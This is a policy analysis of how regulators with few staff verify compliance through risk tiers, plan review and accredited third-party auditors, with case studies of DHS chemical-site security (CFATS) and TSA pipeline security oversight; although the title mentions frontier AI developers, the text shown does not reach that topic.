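# How small regulators verify many regulated companies: plan review, accredited third-party auditors, and what this means for frontier AI developers

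## Why regulators with few staff rely on risk tiers, written plans and outside auditors

Regulatory verification means finding out whether companies do what safety, security or environmental law requires. It usually consists of two jobs. In plan review, officials read a company's written safety or security plan and decide whether it is good enough. In compliance inspection, someone visits the site, or at least examines its records, to check that the company does what its plan or the rule says. Regulators rarely have enough staff to do either job thoroughly. *Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister 2014) reports that around 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had about 1,000 inspectors for 421,000 registered food facilities at home and abroad. The FDA inspected 6 percent of them in a year, a rate of about one inspection per facility every 17 years.

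Regulators review plans only under rules that require companies to write them. A traditional safety rule gives every company the same fixed list of requirements. A plan-based rule sets a goal and requires each company to study its own hazards and write down its own measures, which the regulator can then enforce. Legal scholars call this enforced self-regulation or management-based regulation. McAllister cites two American examples. A Department of Agriculture rule requires food processors to find the points in production where they can remove or reduce a hazard. A workplace safety rule requires certain firms to assess their risk of chemical accidents and adopt procedures to lower it. In both cases, the agency reads the plans and then inspects the companies to see whether they follow them.

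Regulators let a company write its own plan because it knows its plant better than any official does, but this makes both review and inspection harder. With a fixed list of requirements, there is no plan to review, and an inspector can use the same form at every site. When each company has its own plan, the reviewer has to know the process well enough to notice a hazard the company left out, and the inspector has to check each site against a different standard. A company can also follow a poor plan perfectly, so a clean inspection is good evidence of safety only if the plan was reviewed well.

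In a September 2012 draft of *Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance*, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, wrote that outside checkers are more likely to reach unreliable and inconsistent findings when a standard lacks clear requirements that they can assess objectively. ACUS dropped that wording from the version it adopted, though the reasoning seems sound. But food-auditing researchers cited by McAllister found that auditors who tick boxes on a checklist can miss a serious risk that isn't on it.

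### The workload formula

How many people a regulator needs follows from four quantities:

inspectors = companies × checks per year × person-days per check ÷ working days per inspector per year

A hypothetical regulator that wants to check each of its 3,000 sites every two years must do 1,500 checks a year. If each check takes 10 person-days, including preparation, travel and the write-up, and an inspector has 200 working days a year, the regulator needs 1,500 × 10 ÷ 200 = 75 inspectors. Ten person-days is a reasonable assumption, since the FDA's figures work out to roughly 25 food inspections per inspector per year, or one every eight working days if inspectors did nothing else.

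With 20 inspectors, the same regulator would have 4,000 person-days a year, enough for 400 checks, so it could visit each site once every seven and a half years.

The same arithmetic applies to plan review, except that all the plans arrive at about the same time when a new rule takes effect. If a review takes five person-days, 3,000 plans need 15,000 person-days, so an office of 15 reviewers will take five years to review them before it looks at any revisions.

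The number of days each inspector can work hardly changes, except when training reduces it. The number of companies depends mostly on the threshold in the law. That leaves the regulator to adjust how often it checks each company and how much work goes into each check, and sometimes a legislature has fixed the frequency too. Congress told the FDA to inspect domestic makers of higher-risk medical devices at least every two years. But in 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FDA was inspecting high-risk domestic plants every three years and medium-risk ones every five. For foreign plants, the intervals were six years for high-risk plants and 27 for medium-risk ones.

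### Ways to close the gap

Those FDA intervals amount to tiering, the sorting of companies by risk so that scarce staff go to the riskiest first. Suppose the invented regulator deliberately does the same, checking 300 top-tier sites every year and 900 others every three years, and giving the remaining 1,800 a five-day check once a decade. The total falls from 15,000 person-days a year to 6,900, and from 75 inspectors to about 35. But the sorting often depends on information that the companies supply, and a dangerous site wrongly placed in the bottom tier may go ten years before anyone notices.

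Sampling cuts the work further. An inspector can read 30 maintenance records instead of 3,000, or the regulator can visit a few sites chosen at random. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 sites (5 percent) have a serious breach. A random sample of 60 sites has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), but on average it will include only three. Sampling is therefore good for detecting that breaches exist and estimating how common they are, and the chance of a visit may deter some companies, but it misses most of the sites with breaches.

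Templates speed up plan review because reviewers know where to find each item. They also make a plan-based rule more like a fixed checklist, because companies will tend to fill in the boxes and stop there.

The cheapest option is to let companies assess themselves and report the results. ACUS accepts that this can be adequate for some purposes, but Energy Star, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) label for efficient appliances, relied on manufacturers' own declarations until a GAO investigation showed that fraud and abuse were possible. The EPA brought in outside certifiers in 2011. Some regulators go further than self-assessment and use delegation, in which employees of the regulated company make findings on the regulator's behalf.

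All of these reduce the amount of checking that government staff do, and most reduce the amount that anyone independent does. With third-party auditors, the 15,000 person-days of site work still get done, but by people who are not on the government's payroll.

### Who counts as a third party

The terms first-party, second-party and third-party come from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. In a first-party check, the company examines itself. In a second-party check, the examiner has an interest as a user, as when a supermarket audits its supplier. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of both the company and the user. Buyers and regulators can combine these checks according to how much assurance they want. A manufacturer's own test may be enough for a minor matter. An accredited laboratory's test gives more confidence, and certification by an accredited body gives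 still more because the certifier must also keep monitoring after the first approval.

*Regulation by Third-Party Verification* (McAllister, 2012) defines a third party as an external private auditor or consultant whom the regulated company pays. In these programs, the company usually chooses the auditor too. The auditor is independent in that it belongs to a separate organization, but it has a business reason to keep the client happy. Whether that changes what auditors report is an empirical question.

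### From regulator to company: the accreditation chain

A regulator that has too few inspectors may also have too few people to vet hundreds of auditors. The common solution is to approve an accreditation body, which decides which auditors are competent and independent enough. The accredited auditors then examine companies and certify those that meet the rule. International standards cover both accreditation bodies (ISO/IEC 17011) and certifiers (ISO/IEC 17065), and accreditation bodies evaluate one another through international associations. Some regulators do without an accreditation body and accredit auditors themselves.

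McAllister's *Third-Party Programs Final Report* (2012), written for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), examines how US federal agencies use third parties to check compliance. Her 2014 article follows it closely. She reviewed statutes, rules and reports, conducted twenty interviews, and found problems at every stage of third-party verification. Her study covered eight programs at six agencies: imported food, children's products, medical devices, telecommunications equipment, electrical equipment in workplaces, organic food, energy efficiency labels, and water efficiency labels. Congress had required four of them.

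A regulator may fail to supervise the auditors it accredits. The Department of Agriculture must visit the foreign certifiers it accredits for the organic food label. In 2010 its inspector general found that the department had never visited five of the 44, and that 24 had waited more than two years for a visit after conditional accreditation. When officials did visit, they often found major failings, such as certifiers that had missed mislabelled products. The organic program had nine staff in 2007 and sixteen in 2009.

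Regulators can also make mistakes when deciding whom to accredit. Before using private certifiers for imported farmed shrimp, the FDA ran a pilot with six of them and asked each to assess itself against a list of necessary attributes. With few exceptions, they reported meeting most of the attributes. FDA teams then visited their headquarters and found that most certifiers did not fully meet the majority of them. Each visit took at least four people three to five days, or at least 12 to 20 person-days per certifier before any visits to shrimp plants.

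Removing a certifier takes even longer. In 2007 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told the testing laboratory Curtis-Straus that it no longer appeared independent, because an investment firm owned 58 percent of the laboratory and 32 percent of a company making electrical products that needed such testing. OSHA published a preliminary refusal to renew the laboratory's recognition in 2011 and had still not issued a final decision in 2013.

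In the shrimp pilot, FDA staff judged 28 audits against eleven critical elements. Only three elements were met by a majority of the audits, and only one was met by all 28. Only four audits showed that the auditor understood how to identify, evaluate and control the food safety hazards of the process. Some auditors applied other countries' standards, although they had been told to use the American ones. The pilot was small, and a few of the audits were mock exercises. Still, plan-based rules require auditors to judge whether a company has understood its own hazards, and these auditors mostly lacked that skill, even with the regulator watching.

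A joint pilot with Canada on medical device factories had better results. The FDA said it was confident that a qualified auditing organization could plan, carry out and report an inspection, though auditors needed training on requirements outside the standards they already knew. The better results were probably due in part to device auditors having an established international quality standard to work from.

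Last, auditors must report their findings in a form the regulator can use, since the regulator keeps the power to punish. A staff member of an older FDA program for device factories told McAllister that the outside inspectors were very competent but did so few inspections for the program that their reports generally could not support enforcement. McAllister also cites a study of agricultural supplier audits, which found that auditors mostly examined records instead of practices, so their reports may show only that the documents exist.

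McAllister still favoured third-party programs, provided that agencies design and supervise them well. Her evidence is stronger on how the programs run than on whether they increase compliance. To support the claim that they do, she had only legislators' hopes and the reasonable argument that managers behave better when they expect an outside observer. Most of the eight programs test products against set specifications, so their record is an imperfect guide to auditing a company's own safety plan.

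### What an agency should settle first

In December 2012, ACUS adopted Recommendation 2012-7, *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance*. It advises agencies to first consult the bodies that already run such programs and then compare outside auditors with direct government inspection. The comparison should cover whether private assessment is likely to work for the particular standard, how much delay and expense setting it up will involve, what the agency will save, and what companies, especially small ones, will pay. The agency should also ask whether a working market of auditors is likely to develop and whether the agency has the capacity to oversee them.

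Outside inspection and testing can be slow to set up and hard on small companies, and the regulator may still have to check the results. Four years after the FDA set up its device inspection program, only eight of the sixteen outside inspectors had finished their training. After Congress required outside testing of children's products, a trade association of small jewellery makers reported that 16 percent of its members had left the children's market entirely. When the EPA compared verifying greenhouse gas reports itself with using private verifiers, it chose to do the work itself, partly because it would have had to review the reports for consistency even after private verifiers had finished.

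Where companies may choose between an auditor and the agency, ACUS also asked why they would choose the auditor. They might do so if it exempts them from a government fee or if a single audit satisfies several countries.

ACUS called for high degrees of rigor and independence when risks are high. An agency can require auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, make companies change auditors after a set number of assessments, prescribe the work an audit must include, and have results sent directly to the agency. It should also say how it will check the auditors and when it will suspend or remove them. ACUS did not estimate how many staff this takes.

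### Auditing the auditors

McAllister's 2012 law review article describes the agency's new role as "auditing the auditors". The agency would have less work, but it would still have to make and enforce rules on who may serve as an auditor, how companies select one and how the auditor does the work.

Suppose the invented regulator's 3,000 sites hire auditors from 20 accredited firms and keep to the two-year schedule. The regulator then has 1,500 audit reports to read each year, which takes 750 person-days at half a day each. Its own staff also repeat one audit in twenty to test whether the auditor reported truthfully. These 75 back-checks take 10 person-days each, or another 750. The regulator also visits half of the audit firms every year, which adds 160 person-days at 16 a visit, a figure based on the FDA's experience. The total is 1,660 person-days, or a little over eight staff in place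 of 75.

This saves a lot of staff time but gives weak protection against misreported audits. Seventy-five back-checks a year across 20 firms is fewer than four per firm. If a firm misreports one audit in ten, four random back-checks a year will find nothing in about two years out of three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The regulator can do better by targeting suspicious firms or doing more back-checks, but every extra 20 a year requires another inspector.

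The eight must also be able to carry out a full inspection themselves, or they cannot tell a good audit from a bad one. After the shrimp pilot, which involved only six certifiers, the FDA concluded that a working program would need formal training for its own assessors, a central coordinating office and probably new databases.

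## Chemical plant security: one office reviews thousands of plans

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. DHS issued its rule, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), in April 2007 and enforced it until July 2023, when Congress let the program's legal authority expire. A single headquarters office, the Infrastructure Security Compliance Division, ran the program for most of that time. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took over later.

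The rule required food factories, universities and fertilizer warehouses, as well as chemical manufacturers, to report to DHS if they held more than a set amount of any of 322 listed chemicals. Government staff, rather than auditors hired by the facilities, inspected the sites and reviewed the plans. Contractors helped with the plan reviews.

### From online form to compliance inspection

A site that held a listed chemical above a threshold first had to fill in an online form called the Top-Screen. The threshold depended on the danger the chemical posed. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) gives thresholds of 10,000 pounds for butane, which is flammable, and 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which a thief could use as a weapon. Sites reported their location, which chemicals they held and how much of each. The office's software used this information to estimate the harm if terrorists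 released a chemical on site, stole it to use elsewhere, or sabotaged a shipment so that it gave off toxic gas. Sites with low scores had no further duties under CFATS.

The office put the others in a preliminary risk tier, from Tier 1 (the most dangerous) to Tier 4. Tier 1 and Tier 2 sites waited an average of 4.8 months just to hear their tier, according to an inspector general's finding cited in *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (Shea, 2014), a study for the Congressional Research Service. Each site then wrote a vulnerability assessment, which named its critical assets and their weak points, and the office used this to confirm or change the tier. The site had to write a security plan only after that.

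The plan had to explain how the site met, or would meet, 18 performance standards in areas such as perimeter security, access control, cybersecurity and background checks. Each standard set a result and left the method to the site. A large campus, for example, might do better with barriers around the chemicals than with a fence around the whole property. The rule also barred DHS from rejecting a plan for lacking a particular measure. Reviewers therefore had to judge whether the site's measures together were strong enough for its tier.

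If a plan looked adequate on paper, the office authorized it and sent inspectors to compare it with the site, a step called the authorization inspection. According to Shea, the site generally had another 45 days to revise its plan before the office decided whether to approve it. After approval, the site commonly had six to twelve months to finish the measures it had promised. The first compliance inspection came about a year after approval, and inspectors were to repeat it at regular intervals. DHS therefore needed a desk review and at least two visits to each site before it could know that the site had carried out its plan.

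### Sorting 40,000 sites

At the start, about 29,000 forms produced about 7,000 preliminary high-risk sites. In testimony for GAO, Caldwell (2013), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gave the position in January 2013. About 40,000 sites had reported, DHS considered about 4,400 of them high-risk, and about 3,500 had a final tier. (The 40,000 may include some repeat submissions, since GAO counted about 37,000 sites two years later.)

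Tiering therefore removed about nine-tenths of the sites from the program before anyone read a plan. According to DHS, as reported by Shea, more than 3,000 sites later left the high-risk group after removing, reducing or changing their stocks of listed chemicals. These changes may be CFATS's most useful result, although some of the sites may have kept their stocks just under the threshold.

The scores used to sort sites were crude. Caldwell testified that they counted human casualties but not economic damage. They also ignored how well each site was protected. Sites had described their protection in the vulnerability assessments, but officials said these descriptions tended to overstate or understate vulnerability, so the office treated every site as equally vulnerable.

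### Why the plans stalled

DHS told Congress in July 2007 that inspections would start by the end of that year. It later moved the date to the fall of 2008 and then to late 2009. It authorized its first plan in May 2010 and did its first authorization inspection that July. It then suspended inspections to revise its procedures and did not resume them until July 2012. By that summer it had authorized about 60 plans.

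Much of the delay was in plan review. Officials told GAO that, under an interim process adopted around the end of 2011, individual reviewers looked in sequence at parts of thousands of plans, and one quality reviewer then checked every plan. Adding people at the earlier stages would not have helped much. Even if the quality reviewer finished two plans every working day, which seems optimistic, 3,500 plans would take about seven years.

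In a memo leaked in 2011, the office's director complained that it could not hire people with the right skills and had not yet developed a process for compliance inspections. DHS had put about $442 million into the program between fiscal years 2007 and 2012, so the office was not simply short of money.

In July 2012 the office began having specialists in physical security, cybersecurity and chemicals review each plan at the same time, together with contractors and field inspectors. Officials called this a "quantum leap", but they had no data on how long reviews took before or after the change. They approved 18 plans between July and December 2012 and expected to reach 30 to 40 a month.

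GAO used that forecast to estimate how long the queue would last. The office had not begun to review about 3,120 plans. Approving them would take 6.5 years at 40 a month or 8.7 years at 30 a month, which GAO rounded to 7 to 9 years. Compliance inspections brought the total to 8 to 10 years, for a program that was already six years old.

This estimate assumed a rate far higher than the office had yet reached. At the actual pace of three approvals a month, clearing the queue would have taken 87 years. But officials thought that later in 2013 they might reach 50 approvals a month, a rate GAO considered too uncertain to include.

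### How the queue shrank

The office approved plans even faster than it had forecast. By April 2015 it had approved 1,727 plans, and 929 were waiting for review. GAO now estimated that the office could approve the rest in 9 to 12 months.

| Position | Plans waiting | Approvals per month | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2013, at the actual pace of late 2012 | 3,120 | 3 | 87 years |
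| Early 2013, at the low forecast | 3,120 | 30 | 8.7 years |
| Early 2013, at the high forecast | 3,120 | 40 | 6.5 years |
| April 2015, at the low rate | 929 | 80 | 11.6 months |
| April 2015, at the high rate | 929 | 100 | 9.3 months |

Approvals don't account for the whole drop, because about 600 sites had left the high-risk group. The 929 also excluded 270 plans already under review and 461 sites without a final tier. Still, the office had become faster. Shea calculated that it averaged 70 approvals a month in the 12 months to October 2014, and made 132 in the last of those months.

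Officials gave GAO several reasons besides the parallel review teams. The office began using a new case management system in December 2013 and had better guidance for reviewers and sites. Companies with several sites could reuse company-wide security procedures and documents. The office also sent smaller inspection teams, which telephoned each site beforehand to help it prepare. During the visit, inspectors could help site staff correct the plan, which probably saved many rounds of letters. But an inspector who has helped write a plan may be less inclined to find fault with it later.

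It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because the office had no baseline. The plans may also have become easier to review, since the office started with Tiers 1 and 2 and Shea noted that plans from the lower tiers might be simpler.

Sites could also submit an alternative security program, such as one based on a trade association's template, and the office worked to get more of them to do so. In December 2014 Congress added an expedited plan for Tiers 3 and 4. It specified particular security measures, which made it somewhat less flexible than an ordinary plan but faster to process. DHS launched it only in June 2015, too late to explain the drop, and GAO reported in 2017 that participation had been limited.

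GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) describes the backlog as reduced but does not say it was gone. In May 2018, 2,466 of roughly 3,500 high-risk sites had approved plans. However, a new scoring method had recently added 1,154 sites to the high-risk group, more than enough to account for the sites without approved plans. The office had probably cleared the old backlog by then and started on a new one.

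### The 2014 proposal for outside inspectors

While the queue was still long, a 2014 House bill proposed letting DHS use outside bodies for audits and inspections. The law Congress passed that December, the Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act, allowed outside inspectors on certain conditions. According to GAO's summary, they would report to a regional supervisor, and DHS would set training standards for auditors and inspectors. This looks closer to hiring contractors than to the programs McAllister studied, in which the company usually picks and pays its own auditor.

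DHS did not take up the offer. Officials told GAO in June 2015 that they had no plans to use third-party inspectors, although they might consider them later. GAO's 2018 account of the program describes inspections by the office's own inspectors.

With the queue of plans nearly gone by mid-2015, the office had less reason to bring in outside inspectors. They would also have done little to shorten the original delay, because in 2012 the office was short of people who could decide whether a plan was good enough. Extra inspectors would have been waiting for authorized plans to inspect.

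### What the office did not check

Faster plan review could not correct mistakes made earlier, when DHS decided which sites needed a plan. Some sites never sent in the form DHS used to decide. In 2013, the year an ammonium nitrate explosion at a fertilizer site in West, Texas, killed 15 people, DHS staff compared their list of sites with the EPA's, matching the two by hand in spreadsheets. They wrote to about 3,300 sites that seemed not to have reported, and nearly half replied that they already had. But 1,056 did have to file, and by April 2015 DHS had found 24 of these to be high-risk and was still assessing 44. DHS also asked all 50 states for lists of chemical sites, and 14 supplied them.

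Other sites sent in wrong information. A site with a toxic chemical had to report a "Distance of Concern", the radius within which a toxic cloud could kill or seriously injure people. GAO randomly sampled 475 sites and recalculated the distance for the 91 that held enough of a toxic chemical to matter. It estimated that 4,173 of 7,749 such sites nationwide, or 54 percent, had misreported the distance. Its low-end estimates were 44 percent of sites, and more than 2,700 sites out of 6,400.

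The errors went in both directions, but at least 1,200 sites reported too short a distance. One site with more than 200,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia reported 0.9 miles when the correct figure was at least 2.4 miles, which makes the danger area about seven times the size reported.

Many of these may have been honest mistakes. Sites calculated the distance with an EPA tool that they already used for accident planning. The EPA let them account for dikes and enclosures that would contain a leak, but DHS told them to leave these out because it was concerned with deliberate attacks. Officials had not checked the results because they assumed that the sites knew how to use the tool.

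This mattered because DHS verified the distance only for sites it had already classed as high-risk, so nobody checked the figure if a site understated it enough to stay out of that group. DHS replied that the practical effect was very small, since it had found only one site in GAO's sample that the error might have put in the wrong category. Extrapolating from that one site gave an estimate of 85 possibly misclassified sites nationwide, with a range from 2 to 543. That range is too wide to show whether the problem was trivial or serious, and GAO could not check DHS's calculation.

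DHS fixed the form in October 2016, when its own software began calculating the danger area and staff began checking almost every submission by hand. By February 2018 they had rejected 1,956 forms. DHS also rescored sites with a method that took better account of threats, vulnerability and economic damage. GAO reports that DHS added to the high-risk group 889 sites it had previously left out, removed 430 and moved another 1,345 to a different tier. GAO attributes these changes mainly to better scoring, though some sites had changed their chemicals. DHS had therefore probably spent years requiring nothing of several hundred sites that belonged in the program.

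Even the approved plans were incomplete. One of the 18 standards included checking staff and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, but DHS had not yet decided how sites should do this, so it approved plans on the condition that it would return to the issue later. The checks started at the highest-risk sites in December 2015, and DHS extended them to all high-risk sites only in July 2019.

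The office began compliance inspections in September 2013. By April 2015 it had done 83 inspections, while 1,727 sites had approved plans. GAO read the 69 inspection reports that were complete as of February 2015. In 34 of them, the site had missed the deadline for at least one promised measure. Inspectors recommended neither a return visit nor any penalty for 21 of the 34. Sites needed between three weeks and a year of extra time, and the office had no written procedure for following up with them. DHS's published performance metric counted a promised measure as in place once its due date had passed, and the office did not correct the figure when inspectors found otherwise.

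The number of inspections then rose from 155 in fiscal 2015 to 1,052 in 2016 and 1,571 in 2017. In 3,553 inspections up to May 2018, the office issued only two orders for corrective action. At one of the two sites, inspectors did not find the chain-link fence or the gate alarm described in the approved plan.

The number of orders, two in 3,553 inspections, is a poor measure of how many sites were following their plans. According to the 2015 findings, almost half of the first sites inspected were behind schedule, and none of them received an order. Officials said they preferred to work with sites until the problems were fixed, which may well have improved security faster than fines would have.

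Trade associations generally thought inspections had improved, although 3 of the 11 that spoke to GAO said inspectors applied the standards inconsistently. DHS attributed the inconsistency to the flexibility of the standards.

### The program at full size, and its lapse

By 2023, CISA was supposed to inspect about 3,200 high-risk sites every two years, or 1,600 a year. Its director told Quartz that it was doing about 160 inspections a month. That is about 1,900 a year, which leaves some room for new sites and return visits. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* puts the number of inspectors at roughly 100, citing their union, so each did about 19 inspections a year. Assuming 200 working days per inspector, each inspection took up to about ten inspector-days, the same as in the workload formula's invented example.

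Congress never made CFATS permanent, so it had to keep renewing the program's authority. In July 2023 the Senate failed to pass a renewal after one senator objected, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program*. On July 28 CISA told the high-risk sites that its authority had expired. It cancelled all upcoming inspections and moved the inspectors to ChemLock, a voluntary program that offers sites free security advice. Inspectors could no longer process reports or handle emails about CFATS.

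The regulated companies wanted to keep the rule. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* quotes the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, calling on Congress to restore it. Supporters cited a DHS figure that sites increased their security measures by almost 60 percent under CFATS. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because GAO found in 2018 that DHS's new way of scoring security plans would not show whether sites became less vulnerable as they put promised measures in place.

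Some months after the lapse, the security publication HSToday published an article, apparently written from CISA's side, estimating that hundreds of security gaps had gone unidentified since July. The estimate was presumably a projection from what inspectors used to find, because inspections had stopped.

### Staff cuts since the lapse

The office was still almost fully staffed more than a year after the lapse, when inspections stopped. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that 214 active staff supported the chemical sector at the end of fiscal 2024, filling 96 percent of the 224 authorized positions. A year later there were 52 staff, enough to fill only a quarter of the authorized positions, though the number authorized had fallen only slightly, to 207.

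| CISA division | Active staff, end of fiscal 2024 | Active staff, end of fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure Security | 71 | 28 |
| Integrated Operations | 143 | 24 |
| Total | 214 | 52 |

Staff numbers fell during the government-wide reductions of 2025. The 2025 count excludes people who were on leave before resigning under one of the government's deferred resignation offers. These numbers cover all staff dedicated to chemical security, including intelligence analysts and coordinators, so they aren't comparable with the 100 inspectors of 2023. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog, quotes a CISA budget summary for fiscal 2026 that shows later cuts of $40 million and 178 full-time positions from chemical security, including inspectors and headquarters staff.

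With so few people, CISA has stopped sending inspectors to advise individual sites and has dropped most of ChemLock's on-site assessments. Representatives of the six companies and three trade associations that GAO interviewed said site operators no longer knew whom to call. They had valued long-standing contacts who knew their plants and with whom they could discuss weaknesses without fear of a penalty. One company recalled that its CISA contact had brought together police, firefighters and a neighbouring railroad when an illegal campfire spread to its fence. GAO chose these companies partly on CISA's recommendation and does not claim they are typical.

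Both the companies and CISA officials considered the end of watchlist checks the most serious loss. A company can fence its site or hire guards, but it has no access to the watchlist. When CFATS ended, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people for about $500,000 a year, and DHS says the checks identified 13 people on the list. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary checks and ask Congress for the authority if needed. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

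CISA has not assessed how the end of CFATS affected security at the sites. Officials said they no longer have the means to identify high-risk sites. The agency finished a draft assessment of risks to the chemical sector in February 2025, but it is on hold while the administration reviews the policy behind it. The last completed assessment dates from 2015. GAO tried to analyze the program's old inspection and enforcement records but gave up because CISA no longer maintains them in a way that keeps them reliable.

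## Pipeline security: a headquarters branch of a few people

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that screens airline passengers, also oversees the security of US pipelines. More than 3,000 companies operate about 2.7 million miles of them, carrying natural gas, oil and other hazardous liquids. The Pipeline Security Branch, the TSA headquarters office responsible for this oversight, had at most 14 staff between 2010 and 2018, and only one in 2014.

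The branch had no binding rule to enforce. A 2007 law allowed DHS to issue pipeline security regulations, but TSA relied on voluntary guidelines. For a report published in December 2018, GAO interviewed security staff at ten pipeline companies. All ten said they had implemented the parts of the guidelines they considered applicable. One had not adopted the recommended limit of three years between vulnerability assessments, because it was short of staff.

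### Voluntary reviews

TSA checked companies through two kinds of visit. In a company review (officially a Corporate Security Review), staff used a list of 222 questions to examine the company's security policies and procedures. In a site review (a Critical Facility Security Review), they inspected a single facility, usually one the company had identified as critical. Both kinds of visit led only to recommendations, such as holding a security drill every year or putting barbed wire on the main gate. Companies could refuse a visit, although TSA officials said none had.

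GAO gave Congress the yearly figures in May 2019:

| Fiscal year | Branch staff | Company reviews | Site reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 13 | 11 | 168 |
| 2011 | 13 | 16 | 65 |
| 2012 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| 2013 | 14 | 7 | 38 |
| 2014 | 1 | 0 | 29 |
| 2015 | 6 | 6 | 46 |
| 2016 | 6 | 5 | 44 |
| 2017 | 6 | 8 | 70 |
| 2018 (to July 31) | 6 | 23 | 56 |

The staff numbers exclude contractors, and the site visits of 2010 and 2011 belonged to an earlier version of the program.

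Officials said they lacked the staff to do more reviews. They blamed the fall in company reviews between 2013 and 2015 on travel restrictions during federal budget cuts and on a reorganization. In E&E News' *Slim TSA cyber staff takes on rising pipeline threat*, a security director at the utility National Grid said the 2014 reorganization had replaced specialists with generalists.

But the number of site reviews did not rise and fall with staffing. The branch did 19 in 2012 with 14 people and 70 in 2017 with six. Contractors probably explain part of this. TSA awarded about $4 million for contractor support on site reviews in fiscal years 2012 to 2016, or roughly $22,600 for each of the 176 reviews in that period. Company reviews had no contractor support until 2018, when two contractors joined and the number of reviews rose from 8 to 23.

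TSA gave priority to the 100 most critical pipeline systems, which by its own estimate carry about 85 percent of the country's pipeline energy. Some companies own several of these systems, so TSA needed only 46 company reviews to cover them all. It did 19 from 2014 through 2017. At that rate, completing all 46 would take nearly ten years.

In July 2018 officials said they aimed to review each company every two to three years, which would require 15 to 23 reviews a year. DHS's budget request for fiscal 2019 gave the interval as four to five years. The branch could meet the stricter target in a good year, but its capacity depended on very few people, and by February 2019 it was down to five employees (FCW, *TSA's pipeline security team has five employees*, 2019). TSA planned to train some of its surface transportation inspectors to assess pipelines alongside their other duties, but had not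 decided how many.

The branch may also have lacked cybersecurity expertise. Six of the ten companies and three of the five trade associations that GAO interviewed doubted that TSA's staff and contractors knew enough to assess cybersecurity fully.

### How TSA ranked the pipelines

TSA chose the 100 pipeline systems that carried the most product in a year. It then ranked them with a scoring tool built in 2007, which combined the threat to each system, its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack. The branch's procedures made this ranking the main factor in deciding which companies to visit first.

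GAO found that the branch had last run the tool in 2014, using volumes from 2010. Officials had given every system the same threat score, saying they knew too little to tell the systems apart, so the score could not affect the ranking. The tool had a field for previous attacks, including failed ones, but the calculation did not use it, and officials could not explain why. The tool also had no measure of vulnerability to cyberattack.

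Officials replied that they had never meant the tool to be a complete model of risk. That is a fair reason for keeping the tool simple, but it does not excuse using old data. GAO had already criticized the tool in 2010, in *Pipeline Security*, for counting the economic effects of an attack but not the effects on public health and safety. The improvements officials were considering in 2018 were nearly identical to those they had considered in 2011.

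The choice of sites depended even more on the companies. For at least 34 of the top 100 systems, the companies reported no critical facilities, so TSA would not do site reviews there. (The data had no figure for ten others.) The number of critical facilities also counted towards a system's vulnerability score, so reporting none may have lowered the system's ranking too.

TSA officials said these companies had enough spare capacity to keep operating if they lost any one facility, and that the branch had questioned them closely about this. That is plausible for some pipelines, because operators can often reroute products. But three of the ten companies GAO interviewed said others might be taking advantage of vague criteria. One criterion was whether an attack could "cause mass casualties or significant health effects", with no number of casualties specified. One company wrote its own, clearer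 criteria and found two more critical facilities.

### Recommendations that nobody tracked

TSA judged whether it had made pipelines safer mainly through reviews, but it had stopped recording what happened after company reviews. Its database of recommendations covered only November 2010 to February 2013. One official said that having a single employee in 2014 was a factor, but the branch did not resume recording when it had six. A newer database held the answers to 79 of the 222 questions, but not the companies' names or the recommendations.

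TSA did track recommendations from site reviews, although those records had gaps too. GAO also found an error in the company-review database that had shifted 50 records into the wrong columns. Officials said their spreadsheet program could not block faulty entries, but GAO found that it could.

DHS accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations. It called the phrase "significant weaknesses" in the report's title "an unfortunate mischaracterization", according to E&E News' *TSA's oversight isn't ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*. GAO later closed all ten recommendations as implemented. TSA put newer data into the ranking tool in 2019, resumed tracking company-review recommendations by April 2020 and clarified its definition of a critical facility that December. An outside review of the ranking method did not take place until 2023.

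TSA's workforce assessment, finished in May 2021, concluded that the agency needed 41 percent more staff for its pipeline work and lacked people qualified in cybersecurity. More than a third of its job descriptions did not match the duties. The assessment included a plan to budget for new positions and recruit people to fill them. GAO closed its recommendation based on that plan, so the closure isn't evidence that TSA hired anyone.

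### From voluntary guidelines to binding directives

In the same month, hackers attacked the Colonial Pipeline Company with ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. On May 8, 2021, the company announced that it had shut down its pipeline, which disrupted supplies of gasoline and other fuels along the East Coast.

TSA responded with a security directive, an order it can issue without public comment if it decides that transportation security requires immediate action. The May 26 directive applied to operators of pipelines and liquefied natural gas facilities that TSA had designated as critical. According to the Federal Register, it required them to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and assess their own cybersecurity.

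In July TSA issued another directive, requiring every designated operator to take specific protective measures. TSA revised it in December 2021, according to a notice from the eRulemaking Program, and rewrote it in July 2022. TSA (2022) described the rewritten version as performance-based rather than prescriptive, and said the industry had given extensive input. The directive had become a plan-based rule that required results such as keeping the pipeline running if hackers got into the office network.

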